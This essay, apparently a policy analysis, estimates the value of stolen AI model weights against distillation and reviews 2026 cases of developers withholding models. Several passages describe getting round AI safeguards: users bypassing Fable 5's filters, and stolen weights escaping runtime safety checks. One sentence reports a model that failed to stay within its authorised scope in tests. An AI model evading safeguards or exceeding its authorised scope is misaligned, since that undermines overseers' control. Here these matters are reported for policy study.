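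Previews and second-hand distillation are the two legitimate routes that could carry enough text to matter. A preview leaks capability only if a partner breaks its terms or loses its records, and no such case has come to light with Mythos Preview. Second-hand distillation doesn't require a leak, because the developer itself sells products that have the internal model's skills. Stolen training sets could matter just as much, but a thief would have to break in to get them.

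Barring theft or a leak by a preview partner, rivals cannot distil a model in quantity until its developer sells either the model or a product trained on it. A product passes on only the skills it has acquired, so the internal model's weights lose value to the extent that the product shares those skills, and abilities missing from the product stay scarce. The date that matters to a thief is therefore the launch of the first product trained on the model, which may come months before the model's own release and may happen even if the developer never releases the model.

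## What stolen weights are worth before and after release

Once a developer sells access to its internal model, or to a product trained on it, stolen weights are worth only what they add beyond the answers customers can buy, though that is still a lot.

### What the weights add to the answers

A thief who steals a model's weights gets all of its ability at once. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), describes a stolen weight file as "immediate, deployable capability", because the thief can run and fine-tune the model without further research. A distiller has to do a good deal of work on the model's answers and still gets only part of its ability.

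The thief also gets a model that nobody else controls. RAND's earlier report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), warns that stolen weights give an attacker a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". With the weights, Z.ai could have tried to train away the safeguards that spoiled its attempt to distil Fable 5. A thief's prompts also stay private. Customers who ask an American company's model about military plans reveal those plans to the company, so an army might prefer stolen weights even if it could buy access to the model.

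The thief can read the model's reasoning in full. In July, Sokhansanj (2026) wrote in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that there was no evidence of distillers getting complete hidden reasoning or the probabilities of individual tokens. Anthropic's September report has since provided evidence that they got the reasoning. But the campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI have described involved only text, not token probabilities.

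The probabilities contain information that text mostly loses. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a developer that has them often "softens" them first. The developer raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is a number called the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose the teacher gives three possible next words 90%, 9% and 1%. At τ = 2, these become about 70%, 22% and 7%, so the student learns much more about how the teacher ranks its second and third choices.

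Someone with the weights can also use on-policy distillation, in which the teacher corrects the student's own writing. This avoids a problem that *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) names exposure bias: a student trained on a teacher's finished text practises continuing good sentences, but in use it has to continue its own sentences, including the bad ones. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reports that the company, an American AI developer, repeated Alibaba's result with Qwen3, matching reinforcement learning on reasoning benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. (It used its own training service, so it had an interest in the result.)

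Rivals may be able to do something similar without the probabilities. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a second model, the discriminator, to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. The student earns a reward when the discriminator mistakes its answer for the teacher's. Both models keep training, so the student can't keep using a trick that fooled an earlier version of the discriminator. The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, and the students trained on its answers to 200,000 prompts from real chats.

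GPT-4o graded the answers. A student with 3 billion weights scored 45.8 before distillation, 47.5 after ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text and 48.9 with the discriminator, while the teacher scored 51.7. The discriminator therefore raised the recovery share from 29% to 53%. A student with 14 billion weights went from 50.0 to 52.1, slightly above its teacher. A model of that size is unlikely to be better than GPT-5 in general, which suggests the test measures good chat answers more than the teacher's full ability. Chi and colleagues also capped answers at 1,536 tokens, too short for long reasoning, and picked the version of each student that scored best. They could not compare their method with real on-policy distillation, because they did not have GPT-5's probabilities either.

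If the method also works for reasoning, the probabilities are worth less to a thief after release. They would still be worth having before release, because the discriminator needs the teacher's answers to compare with the student's.

Finally, a thief can use the teacher as much as the thief's computers allow. The teacher can solve any problem the thief gives it and grade every attempt a student makes in reinforcement learning. Grading every attempt would take far more exchanges than DeepSeek had with Claude in its first reported campaign. No one can close the thief's account or change the model. The thief can also skip the student and add skills to the stolen model by continuing its training from where the developer stopped.

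### Computers and ageing

A thief has to supply the computers to run a stolen model, while a distiller uses the provider's. CNAS counts this among the advantages of distillation for Chinese developers, because it leaves their scarce chips free for other work.

Running one copy of a large model takes little hardware. At one byte per weight, a model the size of Muse Spark Open takes up 816 gigabytes, and a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1,100 gigabytes of fast memory. Suppose the server writes 2,000 tokens a second, counting all the requests it handles at once. Then

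6.4 billion tokens / 2,000 per second = 3.2 million seconds ≈ 37 days

so ten servers could write a training set the size of DeepSeek-R1's in under four days. A hundred servers, or 800 chips, could write 130 billion tokens, the low estimate of what MiniMax took from Claude, in about eight days. Even a company short of chips could use a stolen model as a teacher.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, points out that a thief still has to pay to run any stolen model. For models that need a lot of computing to answer each question, he expects running them at anything like the scale of today's leading models to cost far more than the training the thief avoided paying for. He makes this comparison for a future in which training runs stop growing and developers spend more on each answer instead.

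Ord also notes that the cost of training a model of fixed ability falls by a factor of about four each year as chips and algorithms improve. The training cost a thief avoids therefore shrinks by about 11% a month. After seven months it has fallen by more than half, even if the developer has released nothing.

### A simple calculation

A rough calculation helps to show how these things combine. It is an illustration, and its numbers are assumptions. The unit is a month of exclusive use, meaning what a thief gains in one month from a model that no other outsider can use. The calculation needs three quantities:

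- L is the number of months until release.
- D is the imitation lag, in months from release.
- s is the share of the weights' value that a rival can get after release by using the API and by distillation.

Before release, each month with the weights is worth a full month. After release it is worth only 1 − s, because the rival could have the rest anyway. Once rivals match the model, the weights are worth nothing more. So

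value before release = L + (1 − s)D

value on release day = (1 − s)D

premium = L

ratio = 1 + L / ((1 − s)D)

This example uses L = 3 and D = 4. Three months is plausible for L, since AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reports that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months in internal use and testing before release. Four months is at the low end of the measured lags. Assuming the rival's gains from the API and distillation rise steadily from zero on release day to the model's full value four months later, they average half that value over the period, so s = 0.5. The value of s would be higher for a rival that could put the API to use at once and lower for one that the provider shut out.

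| s | Value before release | Value on release day | Premium | Ratio | Part of the premium due to the model not being on sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 months | 4 months | 3 months | 1.75 | 0 months |
| 0.5 | 5 months | 2 months | 3 months | 2.5 | 1.5 months |
| 0.9 | 3.4 months | 0.4 months | 3 months | 8.5 | 2.7 months |

The better distillation works, the larger the premium for early theft is relative to what the weights are worth on release day. If rivals can get 90% of a released model's value by distilling it, weights stolen on release day are hardly worth the trouble, and weights stolen three months earlier are worth 8.5 times as much. But the premium itself stays at three months, and the total value of the weights stolen early falls from 7 months without distillation to 3.4.

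The last column separates two reasons for stealing early. Suppose that the developer had already put the model on sale. A thief who took the weights three months sooner would still have them for three more months, each worth 1 − s, which comes to (1 − s)L. When the model is not on sale, those months are worth L. The difference,

L − (1 − s)L = sL

is what the thief gains because outsiders can neither use the model nor learn from its answers. At s = 0.5 this is half of the premium. The other half is just the benefit of having a good model sooner.

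Writers on security usually give that second reason. An AI Frontiers article argues that a country that wants to lead, and not just follow quickly, has to steal models "hot off the GPU racks" instead of waiting months for release. The article never mentions distillation. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* likewise calls the theft of internal models the real risk, because they are the frontier of American AI. The concern about early theft in both articles would be justified even if s were zero.

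### When the developer keeps the model longer

In the formula, the premium grows by one month for every month a developer delays release. At L = 9 and s = 0.5, the weights are worth 9 + 0.5 × 4 = 11 months. This assumes that rivals make no progress towards the model until they can query it, so they always need four months from release.

Rivals may not need the release to catch up. Suppose they would match the model by their own work seven months from now, and the developer releases it after nine. The stolen weights then give the thief seven months of exclusive use instead of 11, and would be worth nothing on release day.

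The table shows the value of weights stolen today, with s = 0.5 and D = 4, for different release dates. In the middle column, rivals need ten months without the model's answers, so distilling the model after a release in month 3 would save them three months.

| Months to release | Rivals catch up only by distilling | Rivals catch up unaided by month 10 | Rivals catch up unaided by month 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
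| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 | 6.5 |
| 9 | 11 | 9.5 | 7 |
| 12 | 14 | 10 | 7 |

Delaying a model's release makes its weights more valuable in every column. Moving release from month 3 to month 12 adds nine months of value if rivals depend on distillation, five if they would catch up on their own by month 10, and two if they would do so by month 7. Once rivals have caught up, further delay adds nothing.

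Withholding a model denies rivals its outputs but doesn't stop them from inventing their own methods. They can still copy methods when staff change jobs or talk, but they no longer see what is possible. Epoch AI warns that frontier companies could make distillation much harder by keeping their best models for themselves or for chosen customers. The evidence from Z.ai suggests a loss of months, closest to the middle column.

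### When the months are not equally valuable

The calculation treats every month before release as equally valuable, which is least accurate for hacking. Unknown security flaws that a model finds help an attacker only until defenders fix them. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* urges organisations to fix their flaws before attackers with frontier models can exploit them. AI Frontiers suggests that developers use the months before release as an "adaptation buffer", giving defenders early access so they can find and patch flaws first.

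Suppose the buffer works and the value of the weights for hacking halves every month, starting today. With L = 3, D = 4 and s = 0.5:

value before release = 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.5 × (0.125 + 0.063 + 0.031 + 0.016) ≈ 1.87 months

value on release day = 0.5 × (0.125 + 0.063 + 0.031 + 0.016) ≈ 0.12 months

The ratio is about 16, compared with 2.5 when the months are equal, but the premium drops from three months to 1.75. Defenders may be much slower than this, since nearly all the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unfixed a month after its partners got access. If repairs take that long, the weights stay useful to an attacker well after release. The value of s is also low, because a provider will refuse many of the requests an attacker wants to make.

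General ageing has a similar but smaller effect. If each month is worth 11% less than the one before, in line with Ord's figure, the premium falls from 3 months to 2.7 and the ratio rises to 3.2.

For AI research, the calculation instead undervalues the weights, because the gains last. If a stolen model makes the thief's research 50% faster, as Agent-1 would in *AI 2027*, the thief does four and a half months of work in the three months before release. It keeps the extra month and a half of progress after rivals have matched the stolen model, when the calculation counts the weights as worthless. The gain grows if the thief uses that progress to build a better model sooner. AI Frontiers predicts that automated research will make internal models vastly more valuable to thieves and give developers a reason not to release them at all. Withholding those models would lengthen L for the ones rivals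 most want.

Developers also test and refine a model in the months before release, so a thief who steals the weights early gets a less finished version than the one customers later buy. The thief would have to do the remaining work itself, and the first of its three months might be worth little.

A theft could also shorten L. Banerjee assumes that if a thief sold access to a company's unreleased model, the company would release its best model and undercut the thief, since it has far more computers. If the theft brought the release forward from three months to one, the weights would be worth three months instead of five. He also suggests that a developer could train the model to respond in a recognisable way to a secret passphrase, which would prove whose model the thief was selling. A thief can avoid both risks by using the model only in private, which suits a government laboratory better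 than a criminal who wants to sell access.

### Thieves without enough computers

In comments to investors that leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips to train a frontier model. Huawei could give him only 16,000, or 8% of that, he said, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss just made the case for export controls*. Huawei expected to make 750,000 that year for all of China's AI companies.

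A shortage like this makes stolen weights both more and less valuable. A company that lacks the computing for the training run cannot match the model by itself for a long time, and stealing the weights gives it the result of that run. But it also cannot use the model as heavily as its developer can. Transformer adds that OpenAI planned to run its automated research "intern" on about eight times as much effective computing (computing adjusted for software efficiency) as DeepSeek has in total. If DeepSeek stole that system and used all its chips to run it, it would reach about an eighth of the scale OpenAI planned.

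Release helps such a thief in a way that the formula misses, because customers of the API use the provider's computers. Suppose the thief's own machines let it get 60% of the model's value, and the API would give it 50%, with the two largely overlapping. After release the weights add only 10% a month:

value before release = 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2 months

value on release day = 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 months

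The premium shrinks from 3 months to 1.8, while the ratio rises from 2.5 to 5.5. A thief with few computers has less to gain from stealing at any time, and almost nothing to gain once it can rent the model, unless the provider would refuse to serve it.

### Methods against weights

A thief who breaks into a developer's network might do better to take its methods than its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that certain methods are, in some respects, strategically more valuable than any single model, because a rival can apply them to every model it builds afterwards. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and did much to make chatbots usable. A rival that had learned the technique before its publication would not have gained a model to run, but it could have improved all its later models. The same researchers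 estimate that better algorithms in general increase effective computing about threefold a year.

Methods also leak more easily than weights because they are in code, documents and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some of the most important are short enough to leak in a conversation at a party. Methods may also keep their value after the developer releases a model. Outsiders could see that OpenAI's first reasoning model reasoned, but a subtle training trick may leave no detectable sign in a model's answers.

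Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* made a similar argument in the days of GPT-4. It granted that few people would care if someone stole that model's weights, because the weights worth guarding were those of much stronger future systems. But developers were already working out the methods behind those systems, so it argued that the methods needed protection years before the weights did.

Stolen weights reveal some of their developer's methods, but probably not many. Banerjee thinks they reveal the model's architecture and little else. He makes an exception for a model trained on its developer's internal documents, because a thief could question the model about them. AI Frontiers describes one such model, an internal coding assistant at Google that learned from the company's proprietary data. A model that only staff use is more likely to have this kind of training than one on public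 sale, which gives a thief another reason to prefer unreleased weights.

Banerjee also expects anyone able to steal the weights to have stolen many of the methods already. The weights would then save the thief only the time and cost of training. In Epoch AI's example, a rival that knows a competitor's methods immediately still spends three months on the training run. For a thief with enough computers, weights stolen three months before release would therefore save at most about three months beyond what the methods save, instead of the five in the calculation. A company with 8% of the chips it needs could not produce the model from the methods alone, so it would gain more by stealing the weights.

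## What happened when developers withheld models in 2026

If withholding a model keeps its abilities from rivals, they should take longer than usual to match it. Developers held back several strong models in 2026. The best known is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April but offered only to chosen partners. Its history is the closest thing to a test of this prediction.

### From a leak to general sale

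The first details of the model leaked at the end of March through a misconfigured content management system at Anthropic, according to *The Day After Mythos*. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and set up Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations that maintain important software use it to find and fix security flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the partners. The company also published a 244-page model card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. It was Anthropic's first model card for a model it wasn't selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

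Later that month Anthropic proposed adding about 70 organisations to the original 50 or so, and the White House objected. *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* says officials objected because they feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computers to serve 120 organisations without slowing the service for government users such as the National Security Agency (NSA). No law required Anthropic to comply, but the expansion didn't happen then. Anthropic later let in about 150 new organisations from more than fifteen countries.

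On 9 June Anthropic released two successors built on one model, Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Fable 5 for general sale. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passes certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 also gives worse answers to prompts about building advanced AI. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* reports that users apparently got around the safeguards soon after the release, and that a dispute with the US government followed. The government restricted the model three days after the launch, and Anthropic took it off sale for about 18 days.

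Outsiders waited 63 days for a model of the Mythos class, had it for three days, then lost access until the end of June.

### Cyber risk, distillation or a shortage of computers

Anthropic says it set the limits because such models are good enough at hacking and biology that people could misuse them for cyberattacks or to make dangerous weapons. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) confirmed the hacking ability when it found that Mythos Preview solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. Before April 2025, no model could solve any of them.

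The Economist and Bloomberg both suggested in April that withholding the model would also hinder Chinese distillers. Fable 5's design gives this some support, because distillation is among the kinds of request it is meant to refuse, along with biology and hacking. But that shows what Anthropic worried about in June, not why it withheld the model in April. If distillation had been its main worry, giving the model to competitors such as Google would have been odd.

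Anthropic may have withheld the model because it was short of computers. An op-ed from the Chinese outlet GeekPark, translated by ChinaTalk, notes that Claude had a large outage on the day of the announcement, and the White House objected to more partners partly because of the same shortage. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive counted, but the test doesn't depend on that, since rivals couldn't query the model whatever the reason.

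### How long rivals took to catch up

The best available measure with scores for both Mythos Preview and later open-weight models is The Last Ones, an AISI exercise in which a model attacks a simulated company network in 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026).

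Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, 100 days after the Mythos Preview announcement. Fable 5 had been on sale for about 19 of those days. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 on the same exercise. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the scores.

| Model | Release or announcement | Average steps completed, of 32 | Full attacks in ten runs |
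|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 |
| Leading US models when K3 came out | by July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |

K3 roughly matched Opus 4.6 five months after Opus 4.6 was released, which is an ordinary lag. K3 did not match Mythos Preview, but it came out too early for that to mean much. The table below adds the usual lags of open-weight models to 7 April.

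| Measure | Usual lag | When an open-weight model should match Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months on average | August 2026 |
| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | August to October 2026 |
| AISI's cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months | August to November 2026 |
| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | December 2026 to February 2027 |

The first lag comes from Epoch AI. *How far behind are open models* compares 17 tests and gives the lags for public and private benchmarks. The lag is longer on private benchmarks, which fits the suspicion that developers tune their models to tests they can see.

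Kimi K3.1 Pro probably matched Mythos Preview in general ability on time. Moonshot announced the model on 23 October, and *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Astra is five months newer than Mythos Preview and very likely stronger, so K3.1 Pro has probably passed Mythos Preview too. That puts the lag at six and a half months or less to the announcement, or seven months to the promised release of the weights.

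Mythos Preview's lead could have been much shorter. *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index* (Cross, 2026) reports that by July K3 was already within three points of Fable 5, a later model than Mythos Preview, on the Intelligence Index. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz thought K3 was at least four months behind the closed frontier, with a median guess of six, and noted that an unofficial estimate of its Epoch index put it exactly on the Chinese trend line. He also thought Moonshot had distilled Fable, which others dispute.

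No published result yet shows an open-weight model matching Mythos Preview at hacking. K3.1 Pro would have been the obvious candidate, but Moonshot deliberately weakened its hacking ability. The Indian Express article *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the training data and the reinforcement learning exercises. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own cyber test, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Nobody outside Moonshot has verified these figures. If they are right, Moonshot has a better hacking model in-house than the one it offers, and public tests now overstate how far behind the company is.

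### Two forecasts and one case

Kevin Xu wrote in Interconnected that he expected delayed or limited releases to change little, because not every Chinese developer needs distillation and those that do would find a substitute. He had heard many people predict that such releases would soon end Chinese distillation. Founder Park feared that trailing companies would not be able to distil the best models or even learn how they work.

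The figures for general ability fit Xu's forecast better. Chinese models stayed on trend through the spring, when the best American model was not for sale. But the test is too weak to settle the matter. Anthropic withheld the Mythos class from general sale for nine weeks, and the usual lag is four to ten months, depending on the measure. Even if withholding the model had delayed rivals by nine weeks, these measurements probably could not have detected it. Moonshot had also collected millions of answers from older Claude models, and K3 may have been benefiting from those.

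A long lag wouldn't have proved much either, because Mythos Preview started unusually far ahead. Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, puts it about seven months ahead of the trend on cyber benchmarks. *Over eight months of progress in two* argues from the Epoch index that Anthropic made about half a year's normal progress in two months. Rivals need longer to match a bigger jump whether or not they can query the model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly warns that the recent narrowing of the lag doesn't predict whether open-weight models will replicate Mythos Preview's jump.

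The scenario Founder Park imagined, in which companies no longer sell their flagship models at all, hasn't happened yet. Anthropic resumed selling a model of that class in June.

### The skills that stayed off the market

Hacking ability is a better test than general ability because developers still restrict access to it. Anyone can buy access to Fable, but only vetted organisations get the cyber skills of Mythos. OpenAI similarly put GPT-6 Astra on sale in September but limited its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

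In July, Kimi K3 was close to the American models on general benchmarks but far behind on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, while K3 scored 32.2%. They took full control of the target on 20 of the 41 flaws, and K3 on none. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rates K3 significantly below the recent frontier.

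This pattern is what one would expect if rivals learn little from answers they can't get, and The Decoder's headline suggests that distillation may explain it, but there are other explanations. CAISI's records show Chinese models trailing American ones at hacking since early 2025, well before Anthropic or OpenAI withheld a model on these grounds. Anthropic says that some of Mythos Preview's hacking ability emerged from general improvements rather than deliberate training, so a model slightly weaker overall may be much weaker at the hardest exploits. K3's lag also looks normal, since it matched a five-month-old model on The Last Ones. The cause should become clearer once an unfiltered open-weight model takes the same tests. If none has matched Mythos Preview by the spring of 2027, the case for Founder Park's fear will be much stronger.

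Meanwhile, the hacking skills that developers withhold keep improving. In December, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had beaten Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had failed every time. Zero Energy has stronger defences than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a way in. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so customers would not see these results. A thief might, because many safeguards are separate programs that check requests and answers while the model runs, and copying only the weights leaves them behind.

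OpenAI has also withheld a whole model. Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Rivals could still distil the earlier Astra, so only the difference between the two models was out of their reach. OpenAI has not said how large that difference is.

### Whether closing the API leads to theft

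A company that can no longer query a rival's model will probably turn to another model's API rather than try to steal the weights, as long as developers keep selling access to other strong models. When Fable 5's safeguards got in its way, Z.ai switched to other American models. Anthropic saw no distillation attacks on Mythos Preview, and it has not accused any of the companies it caught distilling of trying to steal weights.

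Even a distiller set on Mythos Preview would have had easier targets than the weights. About 50 organisations had access to it, later some 200, and a stolen password at any of them would give a distiller some of the model's answers. Partners could reach the model through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as Anthropic's own API. CNAS points out that a request sent through a cloud company goes to that company, and that the developer may see little or nothing of it. Amazon promises customers that it won't share their prompts and answers with the model's maker. So the fact that Anthropic saw no attacks is a little less reassuring than it sounds. (It now requires users of Mythos models to accept 30 days of data retention by default, for safety monitoring.)

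When a model is sold through several clouds, its weights presumably have to sit in each cloud company's data centres. A limited preview therefore restricts who can use the model much more than it restricts the number of places where a thief could find the weights.

Intelligence services want hacking tools for their own use, and American developers are withholding models that are good at hacking. ChinaTalk quotes China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC, who complain that Project Glasswing shuts out Chinese security companies. Chinese banks, hospitals and government offices run much of the same open-source software in which Mythos Preview found flaws, but Glasswing's partners hear about the flaws first. A Chinese agency could therefore want the model, or just its list of unrepaired flaws, both to attack others and to protect its own country. It can't get either from a public API. Withholding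 a model because it is good at hacking thus raises the value of its weights most for intelligence services, which are also the thieves best able to steal them.

In December, US officials disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software capable of breaking some encryption standards, according to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高* reports that the NSA warned that an adversary who stole the findings, or reached them through its own research, could in theory decrypt large amounts of sensitive Western data. In a joint statement with other officials, the agency added that the risk was not immediate and widespread. In this case a thief might not need the weights, because the findings are presumably far smaller and easier to steal.

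The idea that closing an API encourages theft is a prediction about motives, and it is more convincing for states than for companies. None of this shows that closing an API has caused a theft.

### What laws against distillation do to the value of weights

Governments can also make imitation harder while a model stays on sale. On 23 April 2026, the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, describing "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mostly in China, to distil American models. It previewed steps to help companies defend themselves and to hold the distillers accountable. A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), which would direct the government to identify, punish and deter such campaigns. The bill's title refers to theft, although distillers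 never gain access to the weights.

If these measures work, stolen weights will keep more of their value after release, as they do when the companies' own defences work. In the last section's calculation, suppose the share of a model's value that rivals can get from the API and distillation falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Weights stolen on release day are then worth three months of exclusive use instead of two. If slower imitation also lengthened the lag from four months to six, they would be worth four and a half months. Stealing the weights three months before release would still add three months of exclusive use, so the policy makes theft more attractive on both dates and makes the date matter proportionally less.

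CNAS lists three ways in which China has tried to overcome American export controls on chips: industrial espionage, distillation, and getting more computing power through smuggled chips, foreign data centres or domestic production. If that is right, blocking distillation should push some of the effort into the other two. The policy may still be reasonable, because distillation through fake accounts is cheap and happens constantly, while stealing weights is hard, and the government may prefer rivals to attempt the harder method. Penalties for distillers may also deter companies from theft, which would surely bring harsher penalties, but they would do less to deter an intelligence service.

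The effect on the value of weights will be small if the measures against distillation fail, as Lambert expects. He writes in Interconnects that fully restricting distillation seems almost impossible with so many routes of access, and that restricting chip sales would do far more. Xu suggests that allowing some distillation might help to keep a competitor behind, reasoning that a student can't surpass its teacher. He then partly withdraws the idea, since hard-working researchers can surpass their teachers anyway.

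### How well developers guard their weights

Reuters, reporting in October 2026 on letters from the American congressman Ro Khanna, found few known thefts of model weights. This is only slightly reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the owner may never notice. A government that had stolen a model would use it quietly, and a company that discovered the theft might hesitate to announce it because of how customers and investors would react. If three thefts had happened, and each independently had a one-in-five chance of becoming public, there would be a 51% chance (0.8³) that none had. The record is also short, because models good enough to interest an intelligence service are recent.

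RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights defines five security levels by the attackers each one should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or just below. At best, their defences would keep out criminals but not a determined effort by a state such as China. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices, said on the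 record that neither was fully at level 3.

Anthropic had already conceded much of this. According to Free Press Journal (2026), the company acknowledged in its August risk report that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against government hackers using advanced techniques. It added that no leading developer had reached the level required. The newspaper's account of Anthropic is therefore supported by the company's own admission, while its account of OpenAI depends on Rosen and the unnamed sources. Within a few weeks in the spring, Anthropic also exposed the plans for Mythos and, according to the GeekPark op-ed, nearly 2,000 source files of its coding tool, Claude Code. Neither leak involved weights, but they don't inspire confidence in the company's security.

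Rosen says that better protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling the supply chain more tightly and giving fewer employees access, all of which would slow the companies' research. Anne Neuberger, a former head of intelligence operations at the NSA, thinks the government should require the companies to do more.

Withholding a model should make its weights somewhat easier to protect. A company can't cut a model off from outside networks while selling its answers to millions of people, but it could if only its own staff used the model. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was worth more to a thief than any model the company had on sale. But Anthropic got little of the security advantage of withholding it, because it was serving the model to partners through three outside clouds.

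### Why developers keep selling

The API is also how these companies make money. Lambert calls it a fundamental offering that no leading laboratory will risk withdrawing soon. He thinks developers could restrict their models to their own products if distillation became an extreme danger, and that competition from cheaper Chinese models might push some to do so anyway.

Anthropic has moved towards selling more. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes programmes through which security teams and life scientists can apply for the restricted skills. The price has also fallen, to $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. With ten tokens read for every one written, a million tokens of output now cost $120 including the input, compared with $375 for Mythos Preview. The lower price helps partners, but it would also help a distiller who got hold of a partner's account.

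There are also signs of Lambert's alternative. Anthropic's Claude Security product now runs on Mythos 5.2. Its customers probably get reports and repairs rather than answers to any prompt, so Anthropic can earn money from the model while giving rivals much less to train on. As long as that lasted, the skill would remain scarce and a spy would still have a reason to steal the weights.
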